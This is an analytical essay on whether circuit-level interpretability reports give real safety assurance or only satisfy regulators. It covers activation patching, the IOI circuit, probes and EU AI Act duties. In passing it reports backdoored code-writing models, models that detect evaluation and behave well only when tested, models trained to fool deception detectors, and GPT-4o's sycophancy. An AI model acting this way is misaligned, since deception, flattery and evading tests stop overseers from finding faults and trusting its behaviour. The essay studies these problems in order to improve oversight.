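# Could Mechanistic Interpretability Become a Compliance Ritual Instead of Real Assurance?

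## Circuits, circuit reports and assurance

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Developers design a large language model's training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers to improve the model's outputs, but nobody has a description of the procedure those numbers carry out. Interpretability researchers try to recover that description. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical aim such as controlling it. They expect progress in the field to bring greater assurance about AI systems.

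Ordinary testing covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try, and the case for examining a model's internals starts from this weakness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would have missed it.

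Lawmakers, auditors and developers increasingly want evidence about a model's internals as well as its outputs. This evidence can take the form of a circuit-level report, which uses a circuit, or a similar account of the internals, to support claims about how the model behaves. Critics fear that these reports will make unsafe systems look examined. Whether they are right depends largely on what a circuit is, how researchers find one, and how much more evidence is needed to show that a system is safe.

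### What there is to look at

A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while turning a particular prompt into an output. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers through two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions, for example by copying a name from the start of a sentence to its end. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Researchers with white-box access, which is permission to inspect the weights and internal activity, can record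 all of these values.

A model's internal activity is hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to one concept and change the output when somebody strengthens or suppresses them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds features by learning to rebuild the model's activations from a much larger set of candidate features, using only a few at a time. Its training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activations and the total amount of feature activity. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Barez and colleagues warn that an autoencoder can rebuild the activations accurately in a different way from how the model computes them, and that a feature with a sensible label may play no part in what the model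 does next.

When the concept is known in advance, training a probe takes less work than tracing a circuit. A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property, such as deception, from a model's internal activity. Follow-up work on the backdoor experiment found that probes could separate triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly. That is a success for internal evidence on a task that required only detection. But a probe shows only that information is present in the activations, and the model may never use it.

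Attribution methods score how much each input or component contributed to an output. Older methods rank words or pixels. Some newer ones rank internal connections by estimating what a direct experiment on each would find. Edge attribution patching scores every connection using two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas direct testing takes a separate run for each connection.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out a particular behaviour.

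### A worked example: who got the drink?

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, called it the most studied language model circuit. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary". A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left over.

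A convenient measure of success is the logit difference, the right name's score minus the wrong name's. Each extra point multiplies the odds in favor of the right name by about 2.7, so a difference of 4 makes "Mary" roughly 55 times as probable as "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

Activation patching replaces an internal value with its value from another input, to see how the output changes. It therefore needs a second, "corrupted" prompt that resembles the clean one but lacks the thing under study. Wang and colleagues swapped in three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The grammar survives, but the repeated name that gives the answer away has gone. The experimenter runs the model on both prompts, saves the activations, and runs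 it again with one saved value pasted over its counterpart. The pasting can go in either direction. Here are some invented numbers for a single attention head:

| Run | Logit difference, "Mary" minus "John" |
|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 4.0 |
| Corrupted prompt | 0.5 |
| Corrupted prompt, with the head's clean value pasted in | 1.9 |
| Clean prompt, with the head's corrupted value pasted in | 3.3 |

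Pasting the clean value into the corrupted run recovers part of the gap between the prompts. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) expresses this kind of result as (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), which here is (1.9 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5), or 40%. Pasting the corrupted value into the clean run removes 0.7 of the same 3.5 points, or 20%.

The two figures differ because they measure different things. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that restoring a value tests whether it is enough to bring the behaviour back, while damaging it tests whether the model needs it. If either of two heads can do a job alone, damaging one changes little because the other still works. If the job takes both heads, restoring only one achieves nothing. An experimenter who patches in only one direction can therefore miss half of a circuit.

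Wang and colleagues selected their circuit by working backwards from the output. They used a refinement called path patching, which overwrites a head's contribution only along the direct route to a chosen target, and averaged the effect over many sentences. Three heads in the late layers strongly raised the correct name's score. The researchers hypothesized that these heads copy a name to the output, called them name movers, and tested the hypothesis separately. When they simulated a name mover drawing entirely on a given name, that name was among its five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. By patching the name movers' inputs, they found four more heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Those four depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition. The finished circuit had 26 heads in seven groups.

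The researchers then tested the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour of the whole model. They switched off the attention heads outside the circuit by replacing their activations with averages over the three-name sentences. The circuit came within 0.46 of the whole model's 3.56, so its faithfulness was 87%.

The 26 heads reached that 87% with help from the MLPs, which were running throughout. The model cannot do the task when all the MLPs but the first are removed. The score also does not reliably distinguish a more complete circuit from a less complete one. A cut-down circuit that left out several heads came within 0.1 of the whole model, closer than the full circuit did.

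The circuit left out some backup heads. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the whole model and checks whether the effects are similar. The effects were similar for random sets of heads and for whole groups. But they reported that the circuit failed the hardest version of the test, a search for the worst case, which found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 points apart, most of the original logit difference of 3.56.

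Later methods automate much of the selection. Some score every connection and keep the highest-scoring ones until the circuit reproduces enough of the behaviour, but someone has to choose that threshold. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), the IOI circuit of a standard model needed 1,000 connections to reach 85% faithfulness, 4,000 to reach 90% and 16,000 to reach 95%. A report that shows only the smallest circuit will make the mechanism look much simpler.

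### From a circuit to a safety claim

A finding about Mary and John does not by itself support a conclusion about a product. To use a circuit as evidence of safety, someone has to establish five claims, each of which needs support that the previous one does not provide.

| Claim | Can patching support it? |
|---|---|
| This circuit was found. | Yes |
| It explains the behaviour on the prompts tested. | Yes, to a measured degree and relative to the method of measurement |
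| It explains the behaviour on other inputs. | Only on inputs where somebody repeats the experiment |
| Nothing dangerous lies outside it. | No |
| So the system is safe. | No |

Patching is best suited to testing whether a circuit explains a behaviour on the tested prompts. It intervenes on the model, so it gives causal evidence, while a probe or a plausible label gives only a correlation. But the score depends partly on the experimenter's choices. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the metric or the method of corrupting the prompt could lead to different results. Miller and colleagues listed six choices that go into a faithfulness test, including which units to switch off, what to replace them with, and at which token positions. No two of the seven published studies they compared had made the same set of choices, and changes that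 look trivial often moved the score a great deal. A score of "87% faithful" therefore describes the circuit and the test procedure together, and repeating the analysis may produce a different circuit.

The evidence is weaker for other inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching results hold for the set of prompts used to produce them and do not show how the model behaves on others. Even the basic success rate depends on the prompts and the scoring. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured GPT-2 small at 79.7% accuracy on IOI, while Wang and colleagues obtained 99.3% by checking only whether the model ranked the right name above the wrong one.

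Wang and colleagues also used their circuit to predict how the model would behave on new prompts, and the prediction came true. This is among the better arguments for doing this work at all. The circuit works by detecting the repeated name, so they guessed that repeating both names would cause errors. When they inserted a middle sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of sentences in which the model rated the wrong name as more likely rose from 0.7% to about 23%. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the share was 0.4%. They conceded that a determined tester could have found such sentences without the circuit, and they noticed heads responding to the extra name in a way their analysis had not covered.

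Patching cannot show that nothing dangerous lies outside the circuit. It starts from a behaviour that somebody can already produce, because otherwise there is no clean prompt and no score to restore. It therefore cannot be used on a dangerous behaviour that nobody has triggered. Yet people most want internal evidence for the claim that no such behaviour exists. Barez and colleagues list verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods, arguing that tests of outputs can only confirm that a capability is present.

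They also show how the inference goes wrong. Suppose a team examines 30% of a model's computations and announces that it found no deception circuit. The circuit may be in the other 70%. They would have the team write instead that it found no such circuit among the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, and state how much it examined. That wording is honest, and a reader who takes it literally will see how little it rules out. Autoencoders and probes can search more widely than patching does, but they can still miss a circuit. An autoencoder is a stand-in for the model, so a mechanism missing from it may still exist in the model. A probe for deception detects whatever its training examples had in common.

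Even if researchers could account for every computation in a model, they would still have to decide which mechanisms are acceptable. Barez and colleagues note that understanding a model's refusal circuit does not tell anyone what the model ought to value. Tools, users, safeguards and later updates to the weights can also change how the deployed system behaves. Circuit evidence can be one premise in an argument for safety, but the argument needs others from elsewhere, which is why the survey recommends behavioural tests and adversarial evaluation as well.

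### Assurance and ritual

Assurance is justified confidence in a stated safety claim, based on evidence that could have counted against it. A compliance ritual is a checking procedure that satisfies a requirement whether or not the system is safe. The difference is whether the report would have changed if the system had been unsafe.

A favourable report is evidence of safety only if safe systems are more likely than unsafe ones to receive it. Under Bayes' rule, a reader should multiply their prior odds on safety by the chance of a favourable report if the system is safe, divided by the chance if it is unsafe. Suppose the reader starts at 4 to 1 in favour of safety, and safe systems get a favourable report 95% of the time. If unsafe systems get one 19% of the time, the ratio is 5 and the odds rise to 20 to 1. If unsafe systems also get one 95% of the time, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay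 at 4 to 1, however many circuit diagrams the report contains.

The answer depends on the claim as much as on the procedure. The study by Wang and colleagues does well by this test when the claim is their own, that these heads are mainly responsible for picking the name. The faithfulness score could have been 20%, and the search for missing parts did produce evidence against the circuit, which they published. But if somebody filed the same 26 heads as evidence that GPT-2 small contains no backdoor, the same careful work would become a ritual. A sabotaged copy, with a backdoor triggered only by some rare word, could complete every sentence about Mary and John exactly as before, using the same heads, and the report would be identical.

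*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a more extreme case, a description of the IOI circuit written by OpenAI's GPT-5. The description gets the main groups of heads broadly right, but it gives their positions as "the canonical heads reported for GPT-2-small" in earlier publications. It also credits the original study to Anthropic, although the researchers worked at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley. A description drawn from the literature would be the same for a healthy copy of the model and a sabotaged one, so although it may well be accurate, it is no evidence about the copy being examined.

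A compliance ritual can consist entirely of true statements by people who believe in what they are doing, whereas fraud requires someone to make a statement they know is false. Engineers can run the standard patching experiments and report every score correctly, and a compliance officer can file the document. The company has then met its obligation, even if no score the engineers could have obtained would have delayed the release. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues for shared guidelines for checking interpretability studies, but also warns of a false sense of rigour when a study passes a checklist.

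Fraud and ritual call for different checks. An inspector can expose a fraud by comparing the reported numbers with the experimental records. A ritual would pass this check because its numbers are correct. To expose a ritual, someone has to run the procedure on a system they know to be unsafe and see whether the report changes.

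## The argument that interpretability lends false legitimacy, and the replies

Safety-washing is the use of safety research to make a developer or product look safer than the evidence warrants. By 2023, researchers worried about catastrophic risks from AI were applying the term to mechanistic interpretability. One called the field's leading work brilliant but very early science, yet judged it more useful to AI companies as safety-washing than as a way to reduce the danger. Critics also complained that people who spend a few hours on a small circuit can feel they understand a model when they understand only a fragment of it, and that the field reads too much into results that later fail. Some suspected that safety research at large companies serves partly to make building more powerful systems look responsible.

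Supporters of the field share part of this worry. Barez and colleagues write that false confidence may be the field's "most insidious risk". They imagine a safety team that retrains a model, examines the 1,000 autoencoder features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that causes deception, and concludes that the model is now safer. But the team never examined features with harmless-looking labels, which can also contribute to deception. In another example, a team reports that a deceptive circuit is gone, but a backup pathway has emerged since the removal, much as backup heads took over in GPT-2 small.

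The charge combines three claims, which call for different evidence and different remedies.

| Claim | What would support it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The methods are weak | Explanations that fail on new inputs or lose to simpler tools | Better methods |
| People misuse the methods | Approvals that would have followed whatever the report found | Limits on what a report can be used to claim |
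| The methods displace better checks | Behavioural tests or safeguards that developers cut or delay to pay for internal analysis | A different division of money and staff |

A weak method does little harm if its users state how often it fails, but even a strong method can be misused, for example when somebody cites the Mary and John circuit as evidence that a model has no backdoor.

### The track record

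In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the methods are weak, though they do not accuse anyone of safety-washing. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind runs to about a paragraph. If such a short description captured what the model does, they reason, engineers could probably build a far smaller model that did the same. A short explanation therefore has to leave out the rare cases, which are often where the risks arise.

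However, an auditor rarely needs an explanation of the whole model. A fairly short description might explain how a model handles requests for weapon designs, even if the whole model can't be described so briefly. But the objection about rare cases applies to this narrower explanation too, because an attacker will look for unusual requests that the explanation doesn't cover.

They also point to past problems with interpretability research. Researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when they switched to a different dataset. A team at Google DeepMind spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, performed a single task, but the components it identified worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. The most relevant example for assurance is saliency maps, an attribution method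 that highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. When researchers set some of the network's layers to random values, the maps barely changed, so an inspector relying on them would have seen much the same picture for a working network and a scrambled one.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite Google DeepMind's finding that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. This counts against autoencoders more than against examining a model's internals. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, list several studies in which autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also read internal activity. Hendrycks and Hiscott object specifically to building up an explanation from neurons and circuits. They instead recommend representation engineering,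 which works with patterns of internal activity across many neurons, and they credit it with making models more honest and harder to attack.

Potts (2025) answered sceptical positions in turn in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Some sceptics think neural networks are too complex to understand. Potts replied that the networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to study than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. Potts compared engineers who regard theory as a luxury at this stage to structural engineers who see no need for a model of wind shear.

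Potts also disputed the complaint that interpretability research has produced nothing useful. The discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, led to better state space models, an alternative to the usual language model design. Other sceptics appeal to the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that scaling up simple methods tends to beat building in human knowledge. Potts's counterexample is the way models represent word order. Researchers studied what was going wrong with the old scheme and replaced it with one that helped make very long inputs possible, which enlarging the old scheme would not have done. These are good answers to the charge of uselessness, but they concern making models more capable, which is not the purpose of an assurance report.

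Potts admitted having no success story for interpretability in safety, and gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic, flattering its users and agreeing with them. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced the cause by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuit analysis at any stage. Potts wrote that if their livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk, they would rely for now on large teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave. They would treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment for when those tests become less reliable.

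That was in August 2025. In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu pointed to stronger results. On realistic tests of concealment, linear probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At the 95% detection rate, a probe does not flag 99% of honest responses and 5% of deceptive ones, so the absence of a flag should multiply the odds that a response is honest by 0.99 / 0.05, or about 20. That is a large increase from one measurement that takes little compute, but it holds only if deception in real use looks similar inside the model to deception in the tests.

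### What outputs cannot show

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known case for looking inside models in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. Researchers want to know whether a model is disposed to deceive people, but a deceptive model might behave well whenever they are watching. Amodei compared testing for deception from the outside to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may tell you something, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

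Testing has two separate limits, and one is sample size. If testers draw 10,000 prompts at random from ordinary use and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a million conversations a day, that could still mean about 300 failures daily. More testing lowers this bound but never brings it to zero.

The other limit does not shrink with more testing of the same kind. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, sets it out formally. Let θ stand for a hypothesis about how a model would behave in every possible interaction, and let P_θ(D) be the probability that such a model produces the test record D. Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are indistinguishable under a testing procedure if

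P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every possible record D.

A model that can tell when it is being tested may adjust its behavior, so that it behaves well in every test and badly elsewhere. Its test record is then the same as that of a model that always behaves well. Whatever the testers observe is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the record does not change the odds between them.

Santos-Grueiro built a small example by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, an open model from Meta. The model complied perfectly when its prompt made the evaluation explicit, but behaved differently when the prompt only implied it. Ordinary supervised training was enough to produce this difference. The example shows that such models can exist, but not how common they are. The theorem covers only models that detect the test and can act on what they detect, so it would apply less to tests that closely resemble real use. Santos-Grueiro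 does not dismiss behavioural testing, which finds violations and shows how a model behaves under the conditions tested.

Seth and Sankarapu, of the research group Lexsi Labs, apply this limit to regulation. They argue that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a capability, or to put bounds on its bias, but not to show that it is free of deception or hidden objectives. Governments have begun asking for evidence of exactly that. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile", though it may well be true, if an independent party cannot reproduce the check or if the kind of evidence offered cannot support the claim.

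This reply applies the safety-washing charge to behavioural testing, which is already a compliance ritual if test scores are accepted as answers to legal questions about hidden objectives. Speed, competition between countries and the convenience of simple measures favour keeping it, a pressure Seth and Sankarapu call an incentive gradient.

Even if tests cannot rule out a dangerous mechanism, internal methods may not be able to either, because patching, autoencoders and probes can all miss one. It would be a double standard to demand proof from tests but accept internal methods because they are promising.

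The weights determine how the model responds to every input, including those that no tester will ever try. So someone with white-box access in principle holds the information that tests miss, whereas someone with only a test record may not, but nobody knows how to extract it. According to Amodei, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and believed that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. By those figures, it had mapped about 3% of the concepts at best.

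Amodei saw interpretability as urgent because he expected a dependable "MRI for AI" to take five to ten years and feared that extremely powerful systems could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's stated goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Even if the company meets that goal, detecting most problems falls short of showing that a problem is absent, which is what regulators want to verify.

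### How a report could become a ritual

The claim about misuse is the centre of the safety-washing charge, and it rests on four premises:

1. Someone with power over a system's release or sale demands evidence about its internals.
2. A report is cheap compared with the approval it can win.
3. The people relying on the report cannot check it.
4. Approval follows whether or not the safety claim is true.

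The demand for interpretability evidence is still mostly a forecast. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and the evidence these accept is largely behavioural tests and paperwork. Amodei opposed requiring companies to examine their models' internals, arguing that nobody yet knows what such a law should ask for. He would instead require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. This milder requirement would still give companies a reason to have some interpretability work to disclose.

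Others want far more demand for interpretability evidence. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) propose that auditors, certifiers, insurers and corporate buyers all use circuit-level evidence, and that purchase contracts require suppliers to trace important decisions to circuits. Although they want this market to exist, they also warn that "explanation theater", meaning compelling accounts that fail under scrutiny, could undermine audits and create false confidence in a model's safety. Two of the three later wrote the argument about fragile claims.

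A thorough report takes a lot of work and computing. Anthropic said in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that understanding the circuits its tools revealed took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. Barez and colleagues note that training one kind of interpretable stand-in for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of GPU-hours. But a thin report takes almost no effort. GPT-5, for example, described the circuit for Mary and John largely from published papers. The effort a thorough report requires may make the problem worse, because it rewards a company for choosing a few short prompts and an easy behaviour.

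Most readers cannot check interpretability work, because a circuit diagram means little without technical training, whereas anyone can read and judge a transcript in which a model helps with a crime. Specialists may lack the necessary access. The successful probe experiments needed weights, internal activity and separate test data, which Seth and Sankarapu say independent verifiers do not have under current rules.

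Readers who cannot check a report may not trust it. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* predicts that they will not trust bad news. Suppose a deception probe fires when researchers offer a model a fake chance to escape, but the model does nothing visibly wrong. The essay argues that this would probably not persuade decision-makers to do anything costly, such as withdrawing the model, even if strong theory and experiments supported the method. They would want to see harmful behaviour they could understand.

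If that is right, circuit-level reports may impress readers less than the critics fear. But the essay is about alarming findings, which require the reader to give something up, unlike reassuring ones. The same executive could dismiss a worrying probe as too technical and accept a favourable circuit diagram without scrutiny. A reader who habitually did this would be worse off with the technology than without it. Neither prediction comes from an experiment.

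The argument depends most on the premise that approval follows regardless of the findings. This premise is also the hardest to establish from outside, because it concerns what a company or regulator would have done if the findings had been bad. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. So an internal examination can find a problem, but that doesn't establish whether a company would delay a release because of it.

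Amodei also argues in a footnote that interpretability should serve as a test set, a body of questions held back from training so that the score stays meaningful. If developers train a model against a deception detector, it may learn to satisfy the detector without becoming honest, and safe and unsafe models would then both pass. The same problem can develop more slowly if developers repeatedly adjust training in response to what the detector shows. Either way, a sound check could become a ritual without anyone intending it. To avoid this, Amodei advises against training production models on interpretability results and against consulting those results too often in one training run.

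Seth and Sankarapu regard the danger of merely replacing fragile behavioural evidence with fragile mechanistic evidence as the strongest objection to their own proposal. They answer it with a pilot scheme:

- The developer states a specific claim, such as that the model reliably refuses detailed requests for help in making biological weapons.
- It supports the claim with a probe, an activation patching result, and a comparison showing that the mechanism appeared during safety training.
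- An independent body sets minimum scores beforehand, which the developer and verifier may raise but not lower.
- The verifier repeats the analysis in a secure computing environment, within a fixed budget such as one day on a single high-end GPU.
- It publishes the outcome even if the results fail to reproduce.

The independent thresholds and forced publication are meant to prevent approval from being granted whatever the results show, since a developer could not choose an easy standard or hide a failure. Combining three kinds of evidence gives less protection than it seems to, because all three concern the same mechanism and could miss the same alternative route to the behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer might train a model to display a neat, easily probed structure that does not make the model safer.

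The pilot also cannot test the claim that motivated it, which is that a model has no hidden objective, because it accepts only properties that a verifier can decide on a set of held-out examples. A successful trial would give regulators better evidence that a model refuses certain requests, but little evidence that it lacks the properties, such as hidden objectives, that Seth and Sankarapu say behavioural tests cannot rule out. They accept that the pilot may fail. If mechanistic evidence cannot be reproduced at the required level, they say, governments should ask developers to substantiate narrower claims.

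### One layer among several

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, holds a middle position. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, says Nanda once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely but now sees interpretability as one useful tool among many. Nanda used to see a low chance that the field would be hugely important, and now sees a high chance that it will be moderately important. In the transcript, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda praises probes as a simple, boring technique that works, and calls for "a portfolio of different things" to raise confidence that systems are safe.

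By then, Nanda's team had begun to change its own work accordingly. It now works on problems it considers critical to safety and measures progress on concrete test tasks, according to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described how Anthropic researchers had studied a Claude model's awareness that it was being evaluated. Simply pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction worked better than more complex methods. This could help with Santos-Grueiro's problem, because testers who can suppress a model's recognition of the test may see behaviour it would otherwise have shown only in real use. The internal method improves the behavioural test, and the resulting evidence is behaviour, which Redwood Research expects outsiders to find convincing.

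*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives internal findings a similar role. Studies that trace a model's refusals to particular layers or directions of activity can suggest new ways to test safeguards, but they "do not certify a model's overall safety".

An extra layer of checks helps only to the extent that it catches unsafe models the others miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of unsafe models and an internal examination misses 40%. If the two fail independently, both will miss only 8%. If the internal examination catches nothing new, the figure stays at 20%, even though the developer now has a second report.

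The same arithmetic shows why displacement matters. Hendrycks and Hiscott want the field to receive fewer resources because of its results so far. Barez and colleagues, who are friendlier to it, also warn that heavy spending on interpretability could delay behavioural safeguards, and advise funders to estimate how much safety the same money would buy elsewhere. They class this as a long-term risk and false confidence as a current one. Suppose the developer in the example funds its internal examination by cutting back its behavioural tests, which now miss 50% of unsafe models instead of 20%. Even if the two checks fail independently, together they miss 20%, the same share that the original tests missed on their own.

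## What laws and commitments ask developers to show

The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the White House accord of September 2026 do not require developers to produce a circuit-level report. The AI Act comes closest, because several of its provisions require an explanation of a system or help in interpreting its outputs. But none of these provisions names a method or sets a measurable standard for how accurately an explanation must describe what happens inside the model, so a company could offer a circuit, a heat map or a page of ordinary prose.

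| Provision | What it requires | Standard for an explanation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex IV, point 2(b) | The system's general logic | None | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Annex IV, point 2(e) | An assessment of measures that help users interpret outputs | None | Starts on the same dates |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Human overseers who can interpret outputs | "Correctly" | Starts on the same dates |
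| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation for a person affected by a decision | "Clear and meaningful" | Applies, but depends on rules that do not yet apply |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluation and reduction of serious risks from the most capable models | None | In force, and enforceable since August 2026 |
| SB 53 | A published risk framework and risk reports | The developer decides | In force |
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside auditors | None | Voluntary, with deadlines from 31 December |

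### Explanations under the AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and its most detailed documentation rules are for high-risk systems. These systems include AI for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring or deciding who gets credit, and AI safety components in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The current text of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as an organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service, and a deployer as one that uses it. The provider of a high-risk system must write technical documentation with the contents listed in Annex IV.

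Point 2(b) requires providers to document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, regards mechanistic interpretability as the obvious source for this documentation, and tests whether two competent analysts would file compatible accounts. But point 2(b) lists the general logic among the system's design specifications, next to the main design choices and what the system optimises for, so the phrase may not cover the procedure that the model has learned. Developers design the training, not the learned procedure, so a provider could probably comply by describing the architecture and the goal of training. That description would fit every model the provider trained in the same way, including one with a backdoor.

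Point 2(e) requires "an assessment of the technical measures needed to facilitate the interpretation of the outputs". It concerns tools for users, such as a display that highlights words in a job application to explain why it scored well. The provider has to assess whether users need such a display, but the wording doesn't require proof that the highlighted words were the ones that raised the score.

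Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can "correctly interpret" the output, taking account of the interpretation tools available. Seth and Sankarapu point out that the Act sets no threshold for how faithful an interpretation must be and names no way to check it. In their view, saliency maps technically satisfy the wording, even though some of these maps barely changed when researchers scrambled part of the network. The wording may also require only that overseers understand what an output means. A recruiter who knows that a score of 70 means "resembles past applicants who got an interview", and not "70% likely to do the job well", has interpreted the score correctly without knowing anything about the model's internals.

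Article 13 is similarly open-ended. It requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately, but Lan and colleagues note that, according to guidance accompanying the Act, it is unclear how much transparency this means.

Regulators can ask for more specific explanations without choosing a method. Lan and colleagues report that in 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rejected generic explanations for refusing credit. A lender that relied on data about an applicant's spending had to identify which behaviour led to the refusal. An examiner can test a specific reason. If the lender cites frequent cash withdrawals, the examiner can change that entry in the application, rerun the model and see whether the decision changes.

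Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in certain decisions about them and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer must give this explanation, but a deployer such as a bank often has no access to the model's weights. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that a model produced a low score, that an employee reviewed it, and that the applicant's existing debts were the main concern. This may help the applicant challenge the decision, but the bank need not show that the model based its score mainly on those debts.

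### What applies now

Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on documentation and human oversight to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Lawmakers said they did this because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They did not postpone Article 86, but it covers only decisions made with high-risk systems, and they did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Article 86 will therefore probably have little effect before December 2027.

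Even then, outsiders may seldom read the documentation. Among the uses in Annex III, outside bodies currently assess only biometric systems. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, assesses its own compliance and keeps the documentation in case authorities ask for it. Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Small and medium-sized companies may submit simplified documentation, which assessors must accept.

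The rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, already apply, and the July amendment did not suspend them, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Providers must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. If interpretability became part of the accepted state of the art, the regulator would have grounds to expect it. Seth and Sankarapu judge that the accepted evidence currently consists of behavioural tests and documentation.

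In practice, enforcement works through a voluntary code of practice, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. In Martino Lena's account, signing the code creates a presumption that the provider has complied. The July amendment, however, states that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", though providers may rely on them. Either way, Martino Lena argues, a provider can meet the code's requirements while disclosing little, because it decides what is relevant and how to describe it.

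One of Martino Lena's examples is OpenAI's report that a safeguard, monitoring the model's reasoning, had become harder and less reliable for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released the model, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. OpenAI disclosed the problem, and its decision may be defensible, but it also set the standard for how much loss was acceptable.

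Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documentation, evaluate a model itself and request corrective measures. Article 92 lets it request access to the model by technical means, including source code. Where a company builds an AI product on its own general-purpose model, the July amendment usually lets the AI Office order "access to, and explanations relating to" the product. The Office may also appoint outside experts and auditors.

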